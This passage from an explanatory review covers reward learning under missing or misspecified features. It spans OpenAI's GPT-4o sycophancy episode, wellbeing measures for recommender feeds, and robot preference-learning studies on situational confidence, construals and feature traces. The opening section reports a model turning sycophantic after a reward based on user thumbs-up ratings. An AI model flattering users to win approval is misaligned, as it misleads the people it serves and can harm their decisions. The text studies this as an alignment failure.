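OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI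 gives no result for the same update without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy they caused.

The checks before release relied on similar signals. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing users given the new version with users who kept the old one, and people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

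A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. People may give one to either flattery or sound advice, and the difference may appear only when they act on what they read. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". Testing the model on more users would have measured their immediate approval more precisely without revealing whether they were approving of flattery or sound advice.

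### What companies now measure

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Some evidence supports measuring behavior over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise after three months. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, visits are more informative than session length because the user's patient self decides whether to visit.

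But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cautions that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. A flattering assistant might score well on this measure. OpenAI's other criterion, whether people did what they came for, is closer to the user's aims, but someone has to infer those aims from the conversation or ask the user.

OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that these reminders could also serve as a measurement. A break gives the patient self a chance to leave, so if many people stop as soon as they see a reminder, the product was probably keeping them longer than they wanted.

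Other work focuses on specific dangers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and described continuing work on recognising signs of distress. Anthropic's post about protecting users' wellbeing reports how Claude models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm, and how the company has reduced sycophancy. These evaluations grade the assistant's replies, which are in the log, so they can catch a dangerous reply but don't measure how the user's life went afterwards.

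In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta describes asking randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests, training a model to predict the answers, and using its predictions in ranking. When the older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. But the question is about interests, and a video about dieting may closely match the interests of someone with an eating disorder.

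### Which wellbeing?

Even if companies could record everything, they would still have to decide what to count as wellbeing. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about this. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theories hold that it goes well when people get what they want. According to objective-list theories, goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

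These theories can label the same user differently. Suppose a woman reads about a distant war for an hour every night. It makes her sad and anxious, but she wants to keep reading because she feels she ought to know, and she has stopped phoning her sister to make time for it. A hedonist would probably label the hour bad for her. On a simple desire theory, it is good for her because she is doing what she wants. On an objective list theory, she has gained knowledge and lost some closeness with her sister, so the label depends on how much each counts.

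The Twitter study shows this disagreement. The engagement-based timeline made readers angrier by 0.27 SD, more anxious by 0.12, sadder by 0.09 and happier by 0.12. It looks worse than the chronological timeline if we subtract the unpleasant feelings from the happiness, but slightly better if we go by whether people wanted to see the tweets.

Desire theories also differ on which desires count. Someone who asks a chatbot to approve an impulsive plan wants approval now, but may wish a week later that it had argued. A thumbs-up records the first desire, while a survey a week later might capture the second. A designer who trains a model on either one has chosen which desire to count, and collecting more of the same data won't show whether that choice was right.

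### Can an imperfect survey still beat engagement?

Companies have to rank items before philosophers agree on what wellbeing is, and a survey may be a better substitute reward than clicks even if it measures wellbeing badly. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve a ranking, because the system has many items to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, showing only the 10% of items with the best predictions raises the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations.

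Companies have seen gains from asking users what they value. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Meta tested its interest survey on more than 10 million users and reports 5.4% more high ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56% of posts in feeds built from interviews about what they wanted, compared with 50% in a baseline feed. Feeds built from a structured form people filled in themselves were not reliably better than the baseline.

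This is good evidence that asking people helps, at least with the things they are asked about, but it is weaker evidence about wellbeing. The figures are Meta's own, and the ratings that improved come from the same kind of survey that trained the model. The model's inputs also include the main ranking system's engagement predictions and other features of behaviour and content, so aliasing is still possible.

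The wording of the question matters too. Workshop participants said that people often answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently, and that "worth your time" is a low standard that many posts meet. A company that tries several questions and keeps the one associated with higher retention may end up with another measure of engagement.

Companies could ask users about their wellbeing, but changes in ranking have little effect on the answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the typical effect on broad measures such as wellbeing is below 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. These results don't rule out an effect of platforms on wellbeing, because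 an average can hide serious harm to a small group, and the experiments miss changes that affect everyone, such as people learning to write angrier posts because such posts spread further.

An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, which a large platform can easily manage. It can show which of two versions of a feed leaves people better off by their own account, but it can't score each post. A company could therefore use it to decide whether to launch a new ranking system, but would still need some other signal to train that system.

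## What does a learner infer when people react to something it cannot represent?

Platforms learn from clicks and survey answers, and robots learn from demonstrations, comparisons and pushes, but both have to explain people's reactions using the features they have. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a woman, and she pushes it away because it is too close to her body. The robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for its distance from her. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table and carries it lower for the rest of the task. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show that a missing concept can leave a gap in the reward and also lead the learner to infer a preference that nobody has.

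The false preference comes from a simple learning rule. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of costs, θ·Φ, where Φ adds up each feature along a path and θ holds the weights. After a push, the standard rule is

θ_new = θ − α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

where Φ_pushed describes the path that the push suggests and α sets the size of the step. If the push cuts the total distance from the table by 0.5 and α is 1, the cost weight on that distance rises by 0.5. The rule makes this change whatever the reason for the push.

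Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent the mistake. A robot can assign a probability to every objective θ it can represent, but the probabilities must sum to 1. Evidence against one objective therefore raises the probability of others, even when all of them are wrong.

### Estimating how well the features explain a person

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, call this problem objective space misspecification. It occurs when what the person wants lies far from every objective the robot can represent. Their remedy starts from a standard model of how people choose. If a person demonstrates a path x, its probability is

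P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x̄))

where the sum runs over the possible paths x̄. With only two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The number β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the objective θ. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at high values the person almost always takes the cheapest one.

Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown and estimate it together with θ. After each demonstration, the robot updates its joint belief b by Bayes' rule:

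b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β)

They call β the robot's situational confidence. Doubling θ and halving β would leave every probability unchanged, so they fix the length of θ at 1 to make values of β comparable.

A made-up example with three paths shows how this works. The robot has two cost features, one for distance from the table and one for closeness to a laptop:

| Path | Distance from table | Closeness to laptop |
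|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the person takes path C because it is the only one that keeps the cup away from her body. If θ puts all its weight on the table and β is 3, the probability of C is only 4.5%. It is also 4.5% if all the weight is on the laptop, and 5.7% if the two features share the weight equally. As β approaches 0, the probability rises to 33% for every θ. Low values of β therefore explain the choice best, so the robot has low confidence in every objective. If she had taken path A, the probability of her choice would have been 91% under the table objective with β = 3.

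The real calculation is larger. Bobu and colleagues considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled paths. This is too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push immediately, so for pushes they use a shortcut. They compare the person's push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

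β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. The formula gives the value of β that maximises β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), the paper's approximation to the probability of the push.

Suppose a person can push sideways or down, only the downward part affects the distance from the table, and λ is 1. The woman in the first example pushes with a force of 5 sideways and 1 down. A downward push of 1 alone would have had the same effect on the table feature, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 25) = 0.04. Most of her effort did not affect the only feature the robot has, which suggests she was trying to change something else. If she had pushed with 0.1 sideways and 1 down, β̂ would have been 100.

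Bobu and colleagues then convert β̂ into a probability that the known features explain the push. They estimate the conversion from earlier recordings in which they told people what to correct. The robot scales its update by roughly this probability, so at 10% the weight on the table feature would rise by about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

### What happened with real people

In the first set of case studies, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, it assigned about the same probability to all its objectives, with little confidence in any of them. Combining the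 12 demonstrations made this result clearer.

The method can also wrongly suggest that a feature is missing. People trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the best path by the robot's formula drops to the table at once and stays there. A single natural demonstration therefore fitted poorly even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the objective. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

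Another 12 people each corrected the arm with a single push, and the researchers analysed these pushes afterwards. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to change (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still noticeably changed the known features, so a robot using the standard rule would have learned from them.

In a user study, 12 participants corrected a robot during four household tasks, with the robot learning under both the standard rule and the new one. Two of the tasks involved a feature the robot could not represent. In those tasks, the new rule kept the robot's behaviour closer to what the researchers had told people to aim for (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights changed less (p = 0.0025). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). In the other two tasks, the rules did not differ significantly,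 though 12 people are too few to rule out a small disadvantage to the new rule. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same user study, so they are not independent confirmations.

The new rule produces these gains by keeping the robot from learning something false. The robot still has no feature for the person's body. The 2020 paper suggests that an assistive robot could dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task, but a robot that dismisses the push in the first example will keep passing too close to the woman. Stopping to ask seems safer, and the paper suggests this for tasks that a person and a robot do together.

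### Correlated features and richer models

Situational confidence works less well when the missing feature is correlated with a known one. In another case study, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but started from a different position. Some of their paths also happened to stay away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. The same thing happens in the three-path example if path B is the one that avoids the woman's body. The laptop objective then gives her choice a probability of 91%, so nothing indicates that a feature is missing.

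Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, confidence fell again, although the laptop objective remained slightly ahead of the others. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal a missing feature that a single demonstration does not, but someone who always sits behind her laptop may never provide that variety.

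Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that a concept is missing, but makes any remaining gap harder to detect. Suppose the designer adds the robot's elbow angle to the three-path example, and it happens to have a cost of 0 on path C and 1 on the other two. An objective that depends only on the elbow angle gives path C a probability of 91%, so the robot has high confidence in an explanation that has nothing to do with the person.

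We can estimate how often such accidents happen. Suppose each irrelevant feature favours one of the three paths at random, and the person demonstrates the task in several unrelated layouts. The probability that at least one irrelevant feature fits every demonstration is 1 − (1 − 1/3ⁿ)ᵐ, for n demonstrations and m irrelevant features:

| Irrelevant features | One demonstration | Five demonstrations |
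|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 4% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

A neural network can combine its inputs in many ways, so more wrong explanations can fit a person's reactions by accident. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. With an expressive set of objectives, the robot can mistake a missing concept for slight noise in the person's behaviour, and only a large and diverse set of reactions will rule out every wrong explanation. Their experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how well the method would work with a large reward model.

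### The hidden-food experiment

Tien and colleagues tested what happens when a neural network learns a reward without access to an important feature. They used the simulated feeding robot from *Assistive Gym* and generated preferences from the simulator's true reward. To get a wide range of behaviour, they replaced between 0% and 100% of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. They then fitted a reward model to the preferences and trained a new policy on the model's scores.

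They compared three cases:

| Reward used to train the policy | Does the reward have access to the food? | Average true return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences, with all relevant features | Yes | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned from preferences, without the food features | No | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward, with a policy that can't observe the food | Yes | 128.9 | 99.0% |

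Without the food features, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. The preferences favoured runs in which food reached the mouth, but the network could fit them only through other differences between the runs. It gave more weight to one part of the distance between the spoon and the mouth, one of the arm's joint angles and two components of the robot's actions. The true reward does not depend on joint angles and penalises actions only for their overall size.

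The experiment separates three possible reasons for the failure. Learning a reward from preferences about food failed when the learner had no access to the food. Learning a reward from preferences can work, as the first case shows, and a policy that can't observe the food can still feed people, as the third case shows.

A good reward can still exist in the remaining features. Skalse and Abate's method, which penalises every departure from a chosen policy, would produce one in the third case, because the policy there chooses its actions without observing the food. The network didn't learn such a reward from the preferences, so this is a failure of identification. A designer can't assume that a learner will find the best available substitute.

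Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. On the runs used to train the rewards, the distance was 0.68 without the food features and 0.17 with them. In most of their other experiments, a bad reward looked close to the true one on the training data and only went wrong when a policy optimised it. Here the error was already visible on the training data, but only by comparison with the true reward, which a designer working with real people doesn't have.

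A reward model can also fail when it has every relevant feature. In the paper's main feeding experiment, such a model predicted 97.6% of new preferences correctly, but the resulting policy succeeded in only 60.3% of runs. In almost all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward moving it further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. The paper also reports problems with irrelevant inputs and with concepts that the model has to build from many simple readings.

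The hidden-food result comes from one simulated task with computer-generated preferences, so the 4% is weak evidence of how often a real system would fail. People also make mistakes when they compare behaviours, which would make a missing feature harder to tell from noise.

### When the person is the one with fewer concepts

An observer can also infer false preferences when it has a concept that the person isn't using. Suppose someone stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer that assumes she knows about the lane might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that a learner must work out which concepts people are using before it can infer what they value.

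They call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. The construal T̃ replaces the true transition probabilities, T, with the ones that the person plans with. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the two are the same. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward R and the construal together from the person's recorded states and actions, ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

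P(ζ | R, T̃) = Π π(a_t | s_t; R, T̃)

The policy π describes someone who plans almost optimally for R in a world that works like T̃. The product includes a factor for every step of the behaviour.

The researchers tested this in mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks obstruct the way, but some contain a lighter square, called a notch, that people can walk through. A person who doesn't notice the notches treats the whole block as a wall. They simulated four people, one for each combination of preferred goal and understanding of the notches, and recorded each in three mazes.

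The hard case is a person who prefers pink and doesn't notice the notches. In one maze she can reach pink without them, and she goes there. In the other two she can't, so she settles for yellow. To see how the inference works, suppose that people head for the best goal they think they can reach 90% of the time, and for the other goal 10% of the time:

| Hypothesis | Expected goals | Probability of what she did |
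|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | Pink, pink, pink | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | Pink, yellow, yellow | 0.729 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.081 |

An observer who assumes that everyone notices the notches considers only the first two rows and gives yellow a probability of 90%. An observer who starts with all four hypotheses equally likely gives pink a probability of 82%. If this observer had not seen the first maze, the probability of pink would have been 34%, because choosing yellow in the other two mazes is equally likely under three of the four hypotheses.

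The simulation showed the same pattern. In the hard case, the standard method confidently inferred that the person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. In the other three cases, the two methods did about equally well.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the construal:

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

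R_max is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor measures the person's largest error in predicting the next state. The possible loss grows with the size of the misunderstanding and with the agent's patience, γ. But the limit is too loose to be useful in a maze like this one. Someone who mistakes an open square for a wall is completely wrong about the next state, which makes the last factor 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20.

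The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 participants and asked whether each person had realised that they could walk through notches and whether they preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% of participants inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other cases. Their average answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's answers and at 0.76 with the standard method's.

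This is limited evidence that people reason about each other's concepts in everyday life. Each correlation rests on four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to notches, so they didn't have to think of this explanation themselves. The study shows that most people can use such an explanation when they know about it, which a learner given only the standard assumption cannot do.

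The same mistake could affect recommender systems. Rane and colleagues point out that if a shopper buys an expensive item without noticing a cheaper one, the system shouldn't infer that she likes expensive things. *Concept Alignment*, a later position paper (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one containing the same amount. If the child chooses the tall glass to get more juice, an observer who assumes that the child understands volume could wrongly infer a fondness for tall glasses.

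An observer can correct this kind of mistake by considering simpler versions of its own model, as in the maze experiment, which used two possible construals. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations offer too many possibilities to list by hand. Removing features from the robot's model also can't explain why the woman pushes the robot away, because her reason involves a feature the model doesn't have.

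### Work since 2025 on attention

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, extend the idea of construals to drivers who habitually overlook certain objects. In their model, a driver picks a set of objects C to pay attention to, with probability

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H_λ(s, C))

where V is the true value of driving as if only those objects existed, |C| is the number of objects, and H_λ represents the driver's habits. The aim is to estimate the strength of these habits, λ, from how someone drives. For example, a driver from a warm place may go straight over a patch of ice because she isn't looking for ice, and a method that assumes full attention has to explain this in some other way.

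The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 trips by each. They estimated drivers' tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than their tendency to ignore parked cars. The simulation penalises hitting a parked car ten times as heavily as hitting a cone, so drivers usually pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits, and their behaviour gives little evidence about those habits. This makes the most dangerous kinds of inattention harder to learn about from ordinary driving.

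They also applied the method to real road scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, but the drivers were still trained agents whose habits the researchers had chosen. Banerjee and colleagues take the reward as known and estimate only the habits, whereas Rane and colleagues infer the reward and the construal together.

Sometimes a person and a robot both represent a feature, but the person doesn't pay attention to it while demonstrating. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

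Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate one for each feature, so that the probability of a path τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here θ_i is how much the person values feature i, and β_i is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of the two affects her behaviour. Setting θ_i = 1 and β_i = 0.1 predicts the same paths as setting θ_i = 0.1 and β_i = 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish between them. If β_i is 0, the demonstrations contain no information about θ_i.

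Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for clarification. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which an agent either takes the feature into account or ignores it. If a feature such as the distance to the laptop varies suspiciously widely, the robot tells people it is uncertain how to handle that feature and requests new demonstrations with this in mind. They report that, in simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, such questions recovered people's preferences significantly better than random questions or passive data collection.

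A language model first rates which features are relevant to the task, so that the person doesn't spend time answering questions about things that don't matter. But if the language model wrongly rates a feature as irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on the same method for detecting neglected features, using it to correct the robot's initial estimate of the reward and to direct people's attention when they compare two behaviours.

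Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they can discover that a person forgot to show something on the list. The robot in the first example could ask the woman how close to the table she wants the cup, but it has no feature that would lead it to ask how close it may come to her.

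## How is a missing concept taught as a learned feature?

The woman in the coffee example can't correct the robot by pushing harder, because the robot has no measure of how close the cup is to her. It needs one before it can learn how much she minds the cup being close. Few people could write a formula that computes closeness from the robot's joint positions, so researchers have looked for ways to teach it by example.

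### Showing where a feature is strong and where it is weak

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, enabled a robot arm to learn a feature it lacks. Each time a person pushes the arm, it estimates its situational confidence, which is low when the known features explain the push poorly. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the arm prompts the person to teach it a new feature. Earlier methods chose a linear feature to add, as TRGREEDY does, or built features that could only be on or off.

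A person teaches the robot a missing feature through feature traces, which are short recordings that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. A trace puts states in order, which people find easier than giving each state a score. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer paper from 2022 on the same method, points out that scoring would take a very large number of scores and that people are unreliable at giving precise ones. To teach closeness to her body, the woman would hold the robot's hand near her chest and draw it away until the distance felt comfortable, then repeat this from other directions and heights.

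A neural network φ learns the feature from these traces. Its input is the raw state, which in the experiments included 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the feature is stronger in state s than in state s′:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

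L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum runs over pairs of states from the same trace, where s comes before s′. If the network outputs 0.8 for the earlier state and 0.3 for the later one, the pair adds 0.47 to the loss, compared with 0.97 if the values are swapped.

The first sum alone would let one trace run from 1 down to 0.6 and another from 0.4 down to 0. The second sum prevents this by pairing the starting states of different traces with each other, and their final states with each other. A pair of starting states adds 0.69 if both have the same value, and 0.81 if one is 1 and the other is 0.

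A few traces produce a lot of training data. Ten 30-state traces together contain 4,350 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that link the starts and the ends. But the order of the states doesn't determine how quickly the feature should fall between them. If a trace has three states, and the first has the value 1 and the last has 0, the loss is smallest when the middle state has the value 0.5, wherever on the path it lies. The woman may mind a cup at 10 centimetres almost as much as one at 5, but her traces don't show this.

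After training, the robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of 0. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and applies the usual learning rule, but only to the weight of the feature that the push changed most. That feature is now the new one. In the coffee example, the penalty for being close to the woman goes up, the weight of the table feature stays the same, and the robot plans a new path.

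### Results with experts and beginners

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert taught a real robot arm six features, including its height above the table, its horizontal distance from a laptop, and whether a cup was upright. The researchers had written a formula for each feature, so they could compare the network's output with the correct value. They compared the two in 10,000 states drawn at random from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace.

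The learned features were much more accurate than an untrained network, and most of them improved with more traces. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features. The hardest feature to learn penalised passing over two objects and, less heavily, passing between them. With ten traces, the network learned the general shape of this feature but not the details.

The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly because the network picked up spurious correlations, so they trained each feature on only one of the two. They therefore had to know in advance that the laptop feature depends on position and the upright cup feature on orientation.

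They compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a reward directly from the raw state using demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. The reward learned with traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations (p < 0.0001). The demonstrations contained more states on average than the traces, so the advantage didn't come from having more recorded states. The researchers accept that deep inverse reinforcement learning might match their method if given many more demonstrations.

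Part of the advantage comes from the information in the traces. Someone who gives a trace has already picked out the one feature that matters, whereas a demonstration mixes several concerns. Traces also pass through bad states, such as the space directly above a laptop, which a good demonstration avoids. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of telling the robot what it is missing, as well as that of the algorithm.

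In a user study, 12 people each taught three features by dragging a simulated robot arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. They gave ten traces per feature after practising on a different feature. The features learned from their traces were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than those learned from an expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. People who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results.

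The 2022 paper adds a harder test in which the robot starts with no features at all. A person teaches up to three features one at a time and then gives one to three demonstrations to show how they combine. The rival method receives 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations for rewards with one, two or three features. Together, the two papers report these comparisons of how close the learned rewards came to the true one:

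| Who taught the features | What the robot lacked | Was the reward more accurate than with deep inverse reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, real arm | One feature | Yes |
| Beginners, simulated arm | One feature | Yes |
| Expert, real arm | Every feature | Yes, overall |
| Beginners, simulated arm | Every feature | No significant difference |

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* suggests that the mouse made teaching difficult, and notes that the rival method had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Both points are fair, but an expert also provided the corrections or demonstrations used to combine the beginners' features, so no beginner taught a whole reward in either study. Judging by the last row, the errors in several rough features may also add up until the method loses its advantage.

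In all these tests, the researchers used their own formulas to judge whether a feature was right. This is a good way to test an algorithm, but it can't be used for a concept that nobody can write down. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. In a real home, the person would have to work out what bothered them about the robot's behaviour and then think of traces that show it. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort may be too abstract for people to know how to teach.

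### Ranking videos

Feature traces worked with a few dozen numbers that described the scene, but many robots work from camera images. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, adapted an existing image network using people's preferences between videos. The person ranks three videos of the task, and the method assumes that the best one is more similar to the second than to the third. If d(i, j) is the distance between videos i and j in the robot's representation, the probability of this judgement is

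P = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

where i is the best video, j the second and k the third. If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is 88%. Training changes the representation to make the person's rankings as probable as possible.

The method measures the distance between two videos by optimal transport, which matches the frames of one with the frames of the other so that the total difference is as small as possible. The robot's reward is higher the more closely its video matches one of a person doing the task well, or of a robot doing it as the person prefers. The method uses the people's rankings only to train the representation, and the matching supplies the rest of the reward.

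The resulting representation has no separate feature for each concept. In the simulations, it was a list of 32 unnamed numbers. A designer can use it to compare two videos, but can't look up a number for "crushes the bag". The ranking also doesn't record the person's reasons. If someone ranks a crushed bag above a dropped one, the network learns that a crushed bag is closer to the ideal, although the person may think of the two as different kinds of failure.

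Tian and colleagues tested the method with a simulated person whose true reward function they had written. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal, and the person wanted it to push them together. With 150 rankings, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it still succeeded about 45% of the time. With a standard reward model trained on the same 150 rankings, it succeeded only about 10% of the time.

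This comparison slightly favours the new method, because its reward also used ten expert demonstrations. But the same matching method did no better than about 10% with several image representations that the researchers hadn't trained on preferences, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result. Heat maps also showed that the standard reward model relied on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the robot's arm and the background, while the new representation relied more on the objects and the goal.

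*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to real robots and real people. The robot had to pick up a cup by its handle, lift a bag of crisps by its edges, and place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the prongs. Collecting 200 human rankings for one such task takes about a day, so the researchers collected only 20. They used the resulting reward to generate 200 artificial rankings and trained the robot's policy on those.

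The person the robot was serving then graded its behaviour as good or bad in 15 random set-ups per task:

| Task | Before training | New method, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Crisps | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

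Averaged over the three tasks, the new method succeeded 67% of the time with 20 human rankings, the same rate the robot achieved with 100 human rankings used directly. The claim that the method needs a fifth of the human data is based on this result. But each task had only 15 trials, so the individual figures are imprecise. For example, 12 successes out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. The advantage over a standard reward model with the same 20 rankings is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 80% and 70% for the cup is not.

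Here a person's judgement replaces the formula, which allows tests of preferences that nobody has written down. The person graded whole runs by the final robot, so the grades cover some of the states that the trained policy visits. They don't show whether the representation is right in other states, or whether the robot handled the cup well for the right reason.

### Asking about a feature the robot already has

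Even with the right feature, the robot still has to learn how much it matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* takes a list of features as given and looks for those whose importance the person's demonstrations left unclear. It extends the earlier work without replacing it, because the features must be supplied before this step can begin.

The robot first sorts its features into three groups. It uses the test from Merker and colleagues to find the unclear features, which the paper calls underspecified, and a language model to find those irrelevant to the task. It assumes the demonstrations showed the remaining features well.

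The robot then changes its beliefs about the weights. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.6 on distance from a laptop, 0.1 on distance from the person and 0.2 on distance from an apple. The robot keeps its estimate for the laptop. It discards its estimate for the person and considers all weights on that distance equally plausible, because she paid no attention to how far the robot was from her. It moves its estimate for the apple close to 0, because the apple is irrelevant.

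Next, the robot shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It chooses the pair from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. An answer is useful if the paths differ mainly in their distance from the person, but the robot learns little if that distance is the same for both, because it can largely predict the answer from what it knows. The robot can also explain which feature it is unsure about, so that the person focuses on it.

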